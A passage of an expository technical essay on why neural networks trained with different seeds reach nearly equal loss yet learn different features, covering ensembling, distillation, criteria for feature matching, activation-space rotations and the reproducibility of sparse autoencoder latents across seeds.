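$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_{s} p_\theta(s)\log\frac{p_\theta(s)}{p_{\theta'}(s)},$$

which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The sum runs over every possible next token $s$.

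The divergence between runs passes through four phases. Until about step 16 of training, all runs give nearly equal probability to every token, so they hardly differ. Between steps 16 and 256 they become still more alike, because they all learn how frequent each word is. They then begin to diverge as they start to use the context, each in its own way. After step 2,000 they slowly become more alike again, at about the same time as induction heads appear. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

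By the end of training, runs agree well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but they differ more on rare words than they did before training, when all of them were close to guessing uniformly. The sample was small, with five seeds per model size and 4,662 tokens of text, but a family of BERT models similarly diverged and then slowly moved back toward agreement.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is the best-known demonstration that models with equal scores can behave differently. It describes 100 runs that each took the same pretrained copy of Google's language model BERT and trained it further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On new examples like those in the training data, every run scored between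 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. Runs with unrelated errors would agree at most 73% of the time, so these runs behaved very similarly on such examples.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the same models on sentences designed so that shortcuts fail. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies only on matching words will wrongly predict that it does. Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. D'Amour and colleagues at Google later called the general problem underspecification. A training recipe can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data that resembles the training data but behave differently on other data.

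*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues sorted the same hundred models by whether a region of low loss connects their weights, and got essentially the same two groups as sorting by success on the misleading sentences. The models seem to use one of two strategies, with no continuous range between them. Jordan found a similar contrast for a thousand networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was at most 0.07 points on ordinary test images, but the variance was at least six times as large on three collections with a different style or origin.

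### The law of large numbers

*a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, a note by the user kh on the forum LessWrong, proposes that runs that behave differently reach nearly the same loss because of a law of large numbers. A network could learn many structures, such as circuits, and each run learns each structure with a certain probability. The loss is roughly an aggregate over all of these outcomes, so a run that misses some structures will usually have learned others instead.

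The simplest formula for this idea is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i X_i.$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss of a network without any of the structures, $g_i$ is the amount by which structure $i$ lowers the loss, and $X_i$ is 1 if the run learns structure $i$ and 0 if it does not. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a run learns it. Then $X_i$ has mean $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the structures are independent, their variances add:

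$$\mathrm{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \mathcal{L}_0 - \sum_i g_i p_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{L}) = \sum_i g_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i).$$

This is the 1/N law with structures as the parts.

Suppose there are 10,000 structures, each of which lowers the loss by one unit when learned, and a run learns each independently with probability 0.5. The average run lowers its loss by 5,000 units. The variance is $10{,}000 \times 0.25 = 2{,}500$, so the standard deviation is 50 units, or 1% of the average reduction. But two runs share only about 2,500 structures, roughly half of what each has learned.

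The spread of the loss does not determine how much two runs share. With equal structures, the expected shared fraction is $p$, while the relative variance of the gain is $(1-p)/(np)$. A recipe with 90,000 structures at $p = 0.1$ and one with 1,111 structures at $p = 0.9$ both have a spread of 1%, but two runs share a tenth of their structures under the first recipe and nine tenths under the second.

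Runs can vary much more if one structure matters far more than the others. If a structure worth 1,000 units, also learned with probability 0.5, is added to the 10,000 small ones, the mean gain rises to 5,500 and the variance to $2{,}500 + 1{,}000^2 \times 0.25 = 252{,}500$. The standard deviation is then about 502 units, or 9% of the mean gain, and the runs fall into two groups, one near 5,000 and one near 6,000. If 99% of runs learned the large structure instead of half, the standard deviation would be only about 2% of the mean gain.

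A small spread therefore limits what can vary between runs, because every term in the variance is positive and no single $g_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)$ can exceed the total. In the model of Kim and colleagues, where the standard deviation of the loss is 0.0082, a structure that half of all runs learn can lower the loss by at most 0.016. A structure that lowers it by 0.1 must appear in more than 99% of runs or in fewer than 1%. For Jordan's image classifiers, a structure that half of the runs learn can change the true error rate by at most 0.066 points, or about seven images in 10,000. If the structures are independent, equal losses are good evidence that runs share the structures that lower the loss most, but no evidence that they share those with small effects.

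The value $g_i$ also depends on the text or images used to measure the loss. The ability to tell a subject from an object hardly affected the ordinary scores of McCoy's models, but it raised their scores on the misleading sentences by dozens of points. This would explain why changing the test data can reveal variation that the usual test does not.

kh rejects the alternative explanation that all runs find the best possible weights and so reach the same minimum, citing experiments on "lottery tickets". In these, researchers train a network, keep only a well-chosen part of its connections and train that part again. It does well from its original starting weights but much worse from new random ones, which shows that training can miss good weights that exist. This argument concerns thinned-out networks, and kh reports the finding from memory. kh is about 95% confident in a typical claim in the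 note but adds that the whole way of talking about structures may soon be out of date.

### When structures depend on one another

Real structures are unlikely to be independent. The general formula for the variance has a second term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{L}) = \sum_i g_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} g_i g_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j).$$

The covariance is positive if runs that learn one structure tend to learn the other, and negative if learning one makes the other less likely.

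Positive covariance arises when one structure is a prerequisite for others. kh argues that gradient descent can build a structure only through small steps that each lower the loss. A structure's probability is then the product of the probabilities of its steps, and structures that share a step succeed or fail together. If 1,000 small structures require the same first step, and half of the runs take it, the structures vary like the single large structure in the example above.

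Even a weak correlation matters if every pair of structures has it. In the example with 10,000 equal structures, a correlation of 0.0003 doubles the spread from 1% to 2%. Oskin's failed runs may be an extreme case of this dependence, since a lack of variety in the early layers would impair everything in the later layers that depends on them.

Negative covariance makes the losses agree more closely than independence would. If two structures are equally valuable and every run learns exactly one of them, the total gain is the same in every run, although two runs learn the same structure only half of the time. This agreement does not require many structures. The limit from the previous section also fails here, because the two structures could be very valuable and still vary from run to run. A fixed capacity has a similar effect. kh mentions the possibility that each run learns a roughly constant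 number of structures. If each run learned exactly 5,000 of 10,000 equally valuable structures, the losses would not differ either.

Jordan offers some evidence about dependence, though for errors on images and not for structures. He proves that the variance of the true error rate equals the average covariance between a run's errors on two randomly chosen images:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}) = \mathrm{E}_{1,2}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathrm{err}_1,\mathrm{err}_2)\big].$$

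A small true variance thus means that a run's success on one image carries almost no information, on average, about its success on another. In one of Jordan's examples, 36.2% of the 60,000 runs classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. He found only a few image pairs that clearly violate independence, and the images in those pairs look alike. Whatever varies between these runs seems to affect a few similar images at a time.

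### Multi-view theory

Allen-Zhu and Li developed a theory in which negative dependence comes from the data. They start from the observation that one can often recognize an object from any of several clues. Headlights, wheels and car windows are each enough to identify a car in a photograph, and most photographs of cars show all three. Allen-Zhu and Li call each clue a view and data with this property "multi-view."

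A network that has learned to recognize wheels already classifies most cars correctly. Those images then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the network has little reason to learn headlights too. It memorizes the few cars without visible wheels one by one. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022), which summarizes the theory, uses an illustration in which these leftover images make up 10% of the training set. Which feature a network learns depends on its random initialization.

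Suppose that 80% of car images show both wheels and headlights, 10% show only wheels and 10% show only headlights. A network that has learned to recognize only one of these features classifies 90% of new car images correctly, whichever feature it learned. Two runs can therefore have the same error rate but make entirely different errors. If 15% of the images showed only wheels and 5% only headlights, the error rate would depend on which feature the network learned, but such differences would average out over many classes.

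Suppose several networks form an ensemble that recognizes a car if any member does. Let $\mu$ be the share of images that show only one view, here 20%. A single network misses half of these images, so its error rate is $0.5\mu$. The chance that neither network in a pair has learned the required view is one quarter, so the pair's error rate is $0.25\mu$. With seven networks, the error rate falls below $0.01\mu$, since $1/2^7$ is about 0.008.

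These fractions match the theorem that Allen-Zhu and Li proved for a two-layer network and artificial data of this kind. With high probability, a single network makes no errors on its training data but has an error rate between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$ on new data. Averaging the outputs of enough independently trained networks lowers that rate to $0.01\mu$ or less.

The theorem also covers distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce another model's outputs instead of the correct labels. A single network distilled from the group again reaches an error rate of at most $0.01\mu$. In Microsoft's *Three mysteries in deep learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li explain why with the example of another car, whose headlights look somewhat like a cat's eyes. The group's output for this image is therefore mostly "car" with a little "cat". A new network cannot reproduce the "cat" part from the wheels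 alone, so it has to learn the headlights.

Distillation helps even when the teacher is a single network of the same kind, which is called self-distillation. The theorem gives an error rate of at most $0.26\mu$ for this case. The student learns one view that depends on its own random start and also has to learn the teacher's view, so it resembles a pair of networks. According to the simple example, self-distillation should bring half the improvement of a large group. In the experiments with six architectures on CIFAR-100, it brought between 29% and 70% of that improvement.

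The theory fits Jordan's image pairs less well. If half of the runs could not recognize headlights, those runs should tend to misclassify all cars without visible wheels. But in CIFAR-10, only a few pairs of images that look alike seem to be misclassified together. So the views that vary between runs must be much narrower than "headlights", at least in Jordan's small network. Views that narrow would be hard to distinguish from kh's many small structures.

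### Do the runs compute one function?

The losses could also agree because all runs compute the same function in different coordinates, for example with their neurons in a different order. In a reply to kh's note, Simon Pepin Lehalleur took kh's position to be close to this, with the weights depending a lot on the training path but the function depending on it very little.

Averaging the weights of two runs does not test whether they learned the same function. Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of separately trained language models, and the averaged models scored close to chance on benchmarks. But the same would happen with two networks that compute the same function but have their neurons in different orders, because averaging would mix unrelated neurons.

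Averaging the outputs does test it, since the order of the neurons has no effect on them. This method is known as ensembling. (The "ensemble" is then a handful of networks, not all the runs that a recipe can produce.) Kim and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that $K$ runs give to each possible next token $s$ and rescaled the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_{\text{avg}}(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k(s)^{1/K}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s}\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k(s)^{1/K}.$$

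Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over a text gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_k - \mathrm{E}[-\log Z].$$

A geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, so $Z$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if all runs give the same probabilities. The gain from ensembling, $\mathrm{E}[-\log Z]$, is therefore positive unless the runs compute the same function, in which case it is zero. For example, if one run gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives each 0.5, the ensemble's loss is 0.11 lower than the average of their losses, whichever word comes next.

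A single run of the 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57. Kim and colleagues trained groups of up to five runs and extrapolated to infinitely many, which gave a loss of 3.34. The gain of 0.23 is about 28 times the standard deviation between seeds. The runs' losses agree to within a few thousandths, but their predictions differ far more than that, so the runs cannot be one function in different coordinates. They may still have much of their function in common, as McCoy's models did.

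The gain alone does not show that the runs have learned different structures. The formula yields a gain for any difference, including random errors that each run adds to the same underlying function. Accuracy is a better test here, because nothing guarantees that ensembling raises it. Allen-Zhu and Li compared several ways of using ten networks on CIFAR-100, with the following accuracies in percent:

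| Network | One run | Outputs of ten runs averaged | Trained jointly as a sum | Distilled from the ten | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66 | 76.85 | 68.88 | 73.74 | 73.14 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 81.51 | 84.69 | 81.83 | 83.81 | 83.56 |
| Network with fixed random features | 31.90 | 38.32 | 41.47 | 31.38 | 27.64 |

Memory limits meant that only four WideResNets could be trained jointly, instead of ten. The jointly trained sum did about as well as a single network or worse, so the gain from ensembling requires the networks to learn separately and does not come from size alone.

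The last row shows what would happen if different runs had different random features from the start. Such a network learns only how to weight the features fixed by its random starting weights. Here joint training beats ensembling, because all the features are available either way and joint training weights them better. Distillation does not help, because a single network cannot acquire the features of the other nine. In ordinary networks, ensembling beats joint training and distillation does help. A single network can evidently learn much of what the ten learn between them, but in a normal run it does not.

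Allen-Zhu and Li also argue against the explanation by random errors. They drew artificial inputs from Gaussian distributions and labeled them with other networks. Accuracy varied more between runs on these data (standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.0 points) than between runs on CIFAR-100, but ensembling did not improve it. A large spread in accuracy therefore doesn't imply a large gain from ensembling. Microsoft adds that ensembles of 100 networks usually do no better than ensembles of ten, whereas fully independent errors would continue to cancel. This argument is weaker than the others, because little independent error is left to remove after averaging ten networks.

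Distillation removes most of the differences between runs but not all of them. Ten distilled WideResNets had a mean accuracy of 83.75%, and averaging their outputs raised it to 84.87%. This gain of 1.1 points is about a third of the 3.2 points gained by ensembling the networks before distillation. If the distilled networks had learned all the views, ensembling them should have brought no gain.

Language models show the same pattern. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, ten jointly trained models had a loss only 0.02 lower than a single model's. But when they distilled a group of eight into a new 300-million-parameter model, that model reached a loss of 3.36. This architecture therefore has weights whose loss is 0.21 lower than an ordinary run reaches, a difference of about 25 times the standard deviation across seeds. For test loss, this is better evidence than the lottery-ticket experiments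 for kh's claim that the agreement between runs is not due to each having found the best weights.

It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from combining different runs. Kim and colleagues distilled by having the teachers generate text and training the new model on a mixture of this text and the original data. With only one teacher, whose loss was 3.71, the new model still reached 3.43, so about two thirds of the improvement did not require a group of teachers. On the multi-view account, the teacher and student already act as an ensemble of two. But the additional text might also help for reasons unrelated to views, for example by preventing the model from memorizing the original data.

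These models were also trained on very little data, making 16 passes over only 200 million tokens. Models trained for more passes with weaker regularization did worse individually, but their ensemble did better, with an extrapolated loss of 3.27 instead of 3.34. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitted models may learn more varied views of the data, but the models may equally have memorized different accidents of the text, which averaging then removes. The rate of improvement does not distinguish between these explanations. The remaining excess loss fell roughly as $1/K$, as expected if independent errors cancel. If an ensemble could use every structure that any member has learned, and each run learned each structure with the same probability $p$, the excess would fall faster, as $(1-p)^K$. But if the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of $(1-p)^K$ would be $1/(K+1)$,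 which is nearly the same as $1/K$.

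## When two networks have the same feature

The number of features two training runs share depends on what counts as the same feature, and the claim that the runs learned different features is neither true nor false until that is specified. For example, suppose two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. They share almost no features if the same feature must be on the same neuron in both networks, but they share all of them if the features only need to be active on the same inputs.

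### Seven criteria, roughly from strict to loose

Under the **same-neuron** criterion, two networks share a feature only if the neuron in the same position carries it in both. Only the strength of the neuron's response may differ. This criterion misses every feature that is carried by different neurons in the two networks or spread over several.

Two features can count as the same if their directions have a high cosine similarity. This criterion allows a feature to involve many neurons. It doesn't depend on when the features are active, so two latents can match even if their encoders respond to different inputs. If the two networks represent the same property along different directions, the criterion doesn't count it as a shared feature.

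**Same activation pattern.** One can instead run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the two features' activations. This ignores coordinates, so it works even for networks of different widths. However, the result depends on the inputs. If every photograph of a car shows both wheels and headlights, a wheel detector and a headlight detector are perfectly correlated. The criterion can also miss a feature that the second network splits into several. If three latents are each active on a different third of the inputs that activate a rare feature, the feature's correlation with each is only about 0.58.

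**Same subspace.** Some concepts may need several dimensions. A network could, for instance, place the days of the week on a circle, which takes up a plane. One then compares whole subspaces and ignores the choice of axes within them. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2,$$

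where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and $k/d$ on average for random ones. If $k$ is close to $d$, nearly any two subspaces pass. The criterion also misses differences in how the networks use the directions inside the subspace.

**Same geometry of similarities.** Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs each network treats as alike. Let each row of $X$ be the first network's activation vector for one input, after subtracting the mean over inputs, and let $Y$ be the same for the second network. The table $K = XX^{\top}$ then contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first network, and $L = YY^{\top}$ does so for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

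$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}.$$

Rotating the first network's activations by a matrix $R$ does not change CKA, because $(XR)(XR)^{\top} = XRR^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$. CKA also ignores the overall scale. But a few strong components can dominate it. Suppose each network has one component with variance 10 and ten components with variance 1, all uncorrelated, and the networks share only the strong one. For a large number of inputs, CKA is $10^2/(10^2 + 10\times 1^2) = 0.91$, although the ten unshared components make up half of each network's variance.

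**Interchangeable layers.** In model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple trained map, usually linear. If the combined network works well, the layers are interchangeable. This test ignores any difference that the map can undo and any feature that the late layers don't use. It can also miss real differences because the map may learn to do part of the computation.

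**Same function.** The loosest criterion compares only the networks' outputs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show how much this can miss about their internals. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built each algorithm into 100 transformers, all at least 96% accurate, and tested whether the similarity of internal representations, allowing for linear maps, could tell the algorithms apart. On a scale where 1 means the algorithms are indistinguishable by this measure, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms.

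Three cases show how these criteria can give different results. The first reorders a layer's neurons, and the second rotates a layer's activation space and has the next layer undo the rotation. Neither changes the network's output. In the third, the network stays the same, but two dictionaries use different axes to describe a concept that occupies several dimensions. The table shows whether each criterion still counts the features as the same when it is applied without aligning coordinates.

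| Criterion | Neurons reordered | Space rotated | Other axes in the same subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same neuron | no | no | no |
| Same direction | no | no | no |
| Same activation pattern | yes | yes | no |
| Same subspace | no | no | yes |
| Same geometry (CKA) | yes | yes | yes |
| Interchangeable layers | yes | yes | yes |
| Same function | yes | yes | yes |

The three criteria that pass every case apply to a whole layer or a whole network, so they cannot identify an individual feature. Anyone comparing features one by one has to choose which kind of difference to ignore.

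### Three axes in one space

Suppose that a concept occupies three dimensions and that the first dictionary describes it with the axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. A second dictionary contains the direction

$$v = \frac{(1,1,1)}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

The cosine between $v$ and each of the three axes is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$, an angle of about 55 degrees, so all three cosines fall below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. A researcher who checks only for matches would conclude that $v$ is new, although the first dictionary can express it exactly as an equal mixture of its three axes.

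Two dictionaries can span the same space without having any matching latents. For example, the directions $(2,2,-1)/3$, $(-1,2,2)/3$ and $(2,-1,2)/3$ are perpendicular to one another and span the same space as the three coordinate axes, but none of them has a cosine above 0.667 with any axis. If a match requires a higher cosine than that, the measured share of common latents is zero, even though the subspace overlap is 1.

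This cannot happen in two dimensions if sign is ignored. The squared cosines between a direction and a complete set of perpendicular axes add up to 1, so with two axes the larger squared cosine is at least 1/2, and the cosine itself is at least 0.707. With $n$ axes, the largest cosine is only guaranteed to be at least $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.32 for ten dimensions. The usual threshold happens to be just below the guaranteed value in two dimensions and well above it in three or more.

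Sign matters for sparse autoencoders because their latents are never negative, so a direction and its opposite are two different latents. A latent in a plane matches only directions within about 46 degrees on either side, which is about a quarter of the circle. Gerasimov and colleagues tested such a case with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The researchers produced activations by adding eight features at a time and trained TopK autoencoders on them with different seeds. The first 80 features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Dictionaries can therefore disagree about latents even when the data contain the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

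### Matching two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling an autoencoder's latents doesn't change what it computes, so a comparison of two autoencoders has to begin by matching the latents of one with those of the other.

They pair the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that gives each latent exactly one partner and maximizes the average similarity over all pairs. They run it once on the encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active, and once on the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A feature counts as shared only if both runs pair the same two latents and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

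Nearest-neighbor matching is simpler. For each latent in the first dictionary one takes the highest cosine with any latent in the second,

$$m_i = \max_j \cos(e_i, e'_j),$$

and several latents may have the same neighbor. The two methods can disagree. Let latent 1 have cosines of 0.9 and 0.6 with the two latents of another dictionary, and let latent 2 have cosines of 0.8 and 0.1. Both have the first latent as their nearest neighbor, and both pass the threshold. A one-to-one assignment has to give the first latent to only one of them. The total is higher if latent 2 gets it ($0.8+0.6$ against $0.9+0.1$), so latent 1 ends up with 0.6 and fails, in spite of its close counterpart.

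Such conflicts seem to be rare in real dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues matched latents by nearest neighbor, using only decoder directions, and then repeated the matching with the Hungarian algorithm. Of the latents that matched under either method, 97.8% matched under both. Paulo and Belrose also found that the choice of method hardly changed the share of common features.

The threshold matters more. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, explains that 0.7 excludes over 99% of the latents for which the encoder and decoder assignments disagree. This is a practical reason for using 0.7, and it comes from one pair of dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable latents fell for every type of autoencoder they tested, but the order of the types stayed the same. Comparing autoencoders at the same threshold is therefore safer than relying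 on any single percentage.

A cosine also needs a chance baseline, because a large dictionary offers many opportunities for a match. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the best of $F$ such cosines is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}.$$

With 16,384 directions in 512 dimensions, this formula gives an average best cosine of 0.195 for random directions, which is a slight overestimate. A threshold of 0.7 is far above that. An average best cosine of 0.3 would also be well above chance here, but it is what chance produces in a small model with 128 dimensions. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives a more exact version of this baseline and applies it to dictionaries for a 128-dimensional transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the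 data, when dictionaries with different seeds still agreed no better than random ones. After more than a thousand passes, their average best cosine approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level. A dictionary that reconstructs well may therefore not have trained long enough to be reproducible.

This baseline assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space. If both dictionaries lie in the same 20 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions usually has a cosine similarity above 0.7, so a match at that level is weak evidence of a shared feature. It therefore helps to run the same method on an untrained network as a control. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable latents largely disappeared.

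Two networks can also have matching features because they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection used the same seed. They suspect that this explains another group's success in matching latents between neighboring layers of a model.

### Aligning two models

Matching features by cosine similarity requires a common activation space, which separately trained models lack. Even if their activation vectors have the same number of entries, the first entry in one model doesn't correspond to the first entry in the other.

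Transformers make this problem worse. Each layer reads the residual stream, a list of numbers, and adds something to it. We can rotate everything the layers write into the stream by a matrix $R$ and have every layer undo the rotation when it reads. With suitable adjustments to the steps that rescale the stream, the outputs stay the same, but a latent with direction $e$ now has direction $Re$. If $R$ is a random rotation, the two directions are almost perpendicular, so a direct comparison would find no shared latents in two networks that perform the same computation.

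One solution is to estimate the rotation first. Feed the same text to both models, and let $A_0$ and $A_N$ be their activations, with one row per token and the mean subtracted. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find

$$R = \arg\min_{O}\lVert A_N O - A_0\rVert_F,$$

where $O$ ranges over all orthogonal matrices, that is, rotations and reflections. The solution comes from a standard factorization: if $A_N^{\top}A_0 = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition, then $R = UV^{\top}$. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so unlike a general linear map it cannot stretch a barely detectable component into a strong one.

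Any feature direction can be rotated onto any other, so calling two features "the same up to a rotation" is uninformative. The same is true of sets of perpendicular features, because a single orthogonal matrix can turn any such set into any other of the same size. The claim is informative only if one matrix must also reproduce the angles between many features, or their activity on particular inputs.

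### McCann's rotation result

In the unreviewed preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) claims that separately trained transformers compute the same function in activation spaces that differ by a random rotation. The evidence comes from nine runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, and from small two-layer transformers that check whether brackets match.

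McCann trained an autoencoder on the activations of one run, applied it to those of other runs, and measured the explained variance. This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse. In the later layers of Pythia, it was negative. After a Procrustes rotation, the same autoencoder reached between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the layer.

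This recovery is weak evidence that the runs share features. As a baseline for the small models, McCann replaced the activations with random noise of the same mean and covariance. The autoencoder reconstructed this noise nearly as well as it reconstructed the rotated activations of another run, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 compared with 0.976 to 0.990. Aligning the directions in which activations vary most may therefore be enough for a good score.

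In a stricter test from the same preprint, McCann fed the activations of two runs to one autoencoder and correlated each latent's activity over the same tokens. In Pythia, the average correlation was below 0.08 without rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation captures something that the runs share, but a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variance. In the post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann counts two runs as having the same feature if a rotation matches their residual spaces, but most latents' activation patterns match poorly even after the best rotation.

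It is also doubtful that the Pythia runs compute one function, since van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement on individual answers among runs of this model family. The premise is more accurate for the bracket models, where three of four pairs had nearly identical outputs. Yet the inner workings of these pairs differed. Their weights were still very different after a search over reorderings and rotations, and the effect of disabling a component in one run predicted the effect in another with a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69.

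McCann asks readers to scrutinize the claim that the rotation is uniformly random. One piece of evidence is the distance between $R$ and the matrix $I$ that changes nothing. For an orthogonal matrix,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace near zero, which for $d=512$ gives a distance of 32.00, and McCann measured 31.99 on average. But a reordering that leaves no neuron in its place also has trace zero and a distance of exactly 32. McCann rules out a simple reordering by showing that $R$ is not close to one. The other main test finds that the eigenvalues of $R$ are spread around the unit circle as they are for random rotations. This doesn't prove randomness either, because moving every neuron along by one position also gives evenly spread eigenvalues. Besides, where activations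 hardly vary, the fit has almost nothing to go on, so part of $R$ may be noise. The tests support the weaker claim that the two spaces have no obvious relation to each other's axes. That is also what one would expect from starting weights that favor no direction.

A more serious difficulty is that McCann also reports high cosines between the runs' dictionaries before any rotation. In the middle layers of Pythia, at least 99% of latents had a partner with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. If the spaces differed by a random rotation and the dictionaries rotated with them, the best cosines should be near the chance level of about 0.2. McCann explains this by proposing that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated space. But a decoder has to rebuild activations in its own model's coordinates, so if its directions represent the model's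 features, they must rotate too.

The dictionaries may instead have kept directions from a common random start. McCann trained the Pythia autoencoders on only 65,536 tokens, compared with a billion for Gerasimov and colleagues, and does not state whether the autoencoders for different runs shared a dictionary seed. If they did, and each direction kept a cosine of about 0.96 with its starting value, two dictionaries would agree at about $0.96^2 \approx 0.92$, whatever the models had learned. Directions that hardly move can still score well on interpretability. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested restricted autoencoders, including a kind whose directions must stay near their random start. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on a measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

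This explanation is a conjecture, but it is easy to test. McCann reports the cosines only before rotation, so one could rotate the first run's dictionary by $R$ and compute them again. They should stay high or rise if the latents represent shared features in rotated spaces, and fall to about 0.2 if the agreement comes from a common start. Retraining the autoencoders with different dictionary seeds would be a second check. McCann also recommends rotating steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behavior, but the experiments transfer them only unrotated. If a rotated vector had the same effect in a second run, it would show that both runs use the direction in the same way, which neither a cosine nor a reconstruction score can establish.

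## How far sparse autoencoder features repeat across seeds

If researchers retrain only the dictionary, the model's activation space stays the same, so they can compare latents directly, without first estimating a rotation.

Paulo and Belrose used this experiment to test a hope about AI safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and Chris Olah had suggested that researchers might then be able to check that a model will never lie. Such a check requires a complete dictionary, because a property that holds for every feature in the dictionary can still fail in the model if a feature is missing.

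### Nine dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens for every dictionary. When they matched the latents of two dictionaries, the cosine similarities fell into two groups. Some latents had a close counterpart, while others were matched with an unrelated latent. Under their criterion for a shared feature, which used a threshold of 0.7, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents.

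They then trained seven more dictionaries, for nine in all. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of a counterpart in each other dictionary, only about 1% ($0.58^8$) would have none in the other eight. The actual share was about 35%, so some latents must recur far more easily than others. Each dictionary therefore had roughly 11,500 latents that none of the others had, or over 100,000 across all nine. The unmatched share fell slowly with each added dictionary, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it significantly better than one that falls to zero.

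An earlier write-up by EleutherAI reports 53% instead of 42% for the first pair, and it reports the 35% figure for three dictionaries instead of nine. So these percentages could be off by about ten points.

On a feedforward layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,072 latents each shared only 30% of them. The model and the dictionaries were both larger than in the Pythia experiments, but larger dictionaries also overlapped less on Pythia alone. The overlap fell when more latents could be active at a time and rose with longer training. Dictionaries of an older design, which uses a ReLU to set negative numbers to zero and penalizes the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty), overlapped more than TopK dictionaries with the same sparsity. Earlier studies had found an overlap of more than 90% on GPT-2 with ReLU dictionaries that were also smaller.

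Latents that recurred in many dictionaries had better automatic explanations on average. But many found in only one dictionary, such as the latent for country names in Supreme Court citations, also had good explanations. A single dictionary therefore misses some directions that a researcher would find meaningful.

### The reappearance probability of a latent

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated the chance of a match for each latent, because a researcher cannot tell which latents to trust from the match rate between two dictionaries. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, up to 64 of them active at a time. They used the same billion tokens in the same order for every dictionary, so only the starting weights differed.

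One dictionary serves as the anchor, and the other $N = 95$ are compared with it. Let $e_i^{(0)}$ be the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the anchor and $e_j^{(k)}$ the direction of latent $j$ in dictionary $k$. The reappearance probability of latent $i$ is

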